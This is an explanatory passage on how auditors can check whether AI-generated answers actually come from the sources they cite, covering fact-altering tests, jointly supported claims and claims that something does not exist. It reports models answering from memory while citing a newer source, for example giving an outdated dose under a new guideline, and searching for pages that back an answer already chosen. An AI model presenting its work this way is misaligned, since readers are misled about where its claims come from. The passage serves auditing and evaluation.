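A standard program for checking support did no better than chance at identifying the answers that the model gave from memory. This was partly a flaw in the program, because the altered passages contradicted those answers and a careful reader would have noticed. But in ordinary use, even a perfect check of support would not identify such answers. The unaltered passage states the same year that the model remembers, so the citation is correct whether the model took the year from the passage or from memory.

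This matters little to someone checking a single claim. If the document states that Berlin is the capital of Germany, the reader has the support they were looking for. It matters more when someone uses the citations they have checked to decide whether to trust the rest.

A supported citation does not prove that the model took the claim from the source, because it may have answered from memory. Suppose a model correctly cites 50 medical guidelines, all old enough to be in its training data. A committee then lowers a recommended dose from 100 mg to 75 mg. If the model answers from memory, it will give the old dose and cite the new guideline. The 50 correct citations could not reveal this problem, because the model's memory matched the source each time. An auditor who wants to know how a system will handle new material should therefore include recent changes and obscure facts in the sample.

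A source chosen after the answer is also weaker evidence about the subject as a whole, because a model that searches for a page supporting its answer can find one even if most pages contradict it.

Testing for faithfulness requires control over the documents the system reads. *ProvenAI* (2026) removes one source at a time and records whether the answer or its citations change. This is a weak test of where a fact came from, because the model may get the same fact from another passage or from memory. Changing the fact is more informative. With a system that answers from uploaded files, an auditor could change 75 mg to 60 mg in a copy of the guideline and see which dose the answer gives. The auditor has to change every mention, including those in titles. Abbas and colleagues at first left the titles unchanged, which roughly doubled the rates they measured because models could still read the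 original year in them.

### Claims that no single passage can support

Some claims are true even though no single passage states them. Several sources may support a claim jointly, and *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) cites earlier work showing that checkers who score passages one by one can't detect a missing step or an unresolved conflict between passages. Checking comparisons, judgments and reports that something does not exist takes more than reading the sources together.

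An auditor can check "drug A is cheaper than drug B" with two comparable prices, but checking "drug A is the cheapest treatment" requires a price list covering every treatment. Without that list, the evidence can support only the claim that drug A is the cheapest of the treatments compared.

A summary should make clear where a judgment such as "the evidence is promising" comes from. If a cited review calls the evidence promising, the summary can attribute the judgment to the review, and the auditor can check the attribution. If the judgment is the summary's own, the auditor can check the facts behind it and whether the summary states a standard and applies it consistently.

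A written standard can reveal errors that would otherwise be missed. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three AI tools all 102 articles and asked which ones discussed the Spanish plume substantially. The tools correctly identified all 18 that did, but they also classed 40–79% of the 84 passing mentions as substantial discussions. These articles all mention the plume, so a reader can find the error only by comparing each article with the written definition of a substantial discussion.

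Whether a source supports a claim that something doesn't exist depends on what the source covers. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of checking whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title, using a page of titles that doesn't contain the phrase. If the page is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If it shows only the top 20 search results, or a complete index of just the main track, the answer is unknown because a paper missing from the page could have the phrase in its title.

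Min and colleagues found that language models from three families tended to treat partial lists as complete when the text did not explicitly describe them as partial. Changing the instructions mostly replaced this error with the opposite one, in which a model answered "unknown" even though the list was complete.

For a claim such as "no study has tested the drug in children", the auditor can ask for the search record, including the databases, search terms, date and number of results read. The auditor can then repeat the search to check that the record is accurate. Testing the search method on a few studies known to exist shows whether it could have found a relevant one. The choice of database alone can determine the result. A search for "Spanish plume" returned 11 results in Web of Science and 183 in Google Scholar, because Web of Science searches only titles, abstracts and keywords.

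If the search result is correct, the summary can report it directly: "A search of PubMed on March 3, 2026 found no trial of the drug in children." An auditor can confirm that sentence by repeating the search, but confirming the original claim would require a list of every study of the drug.
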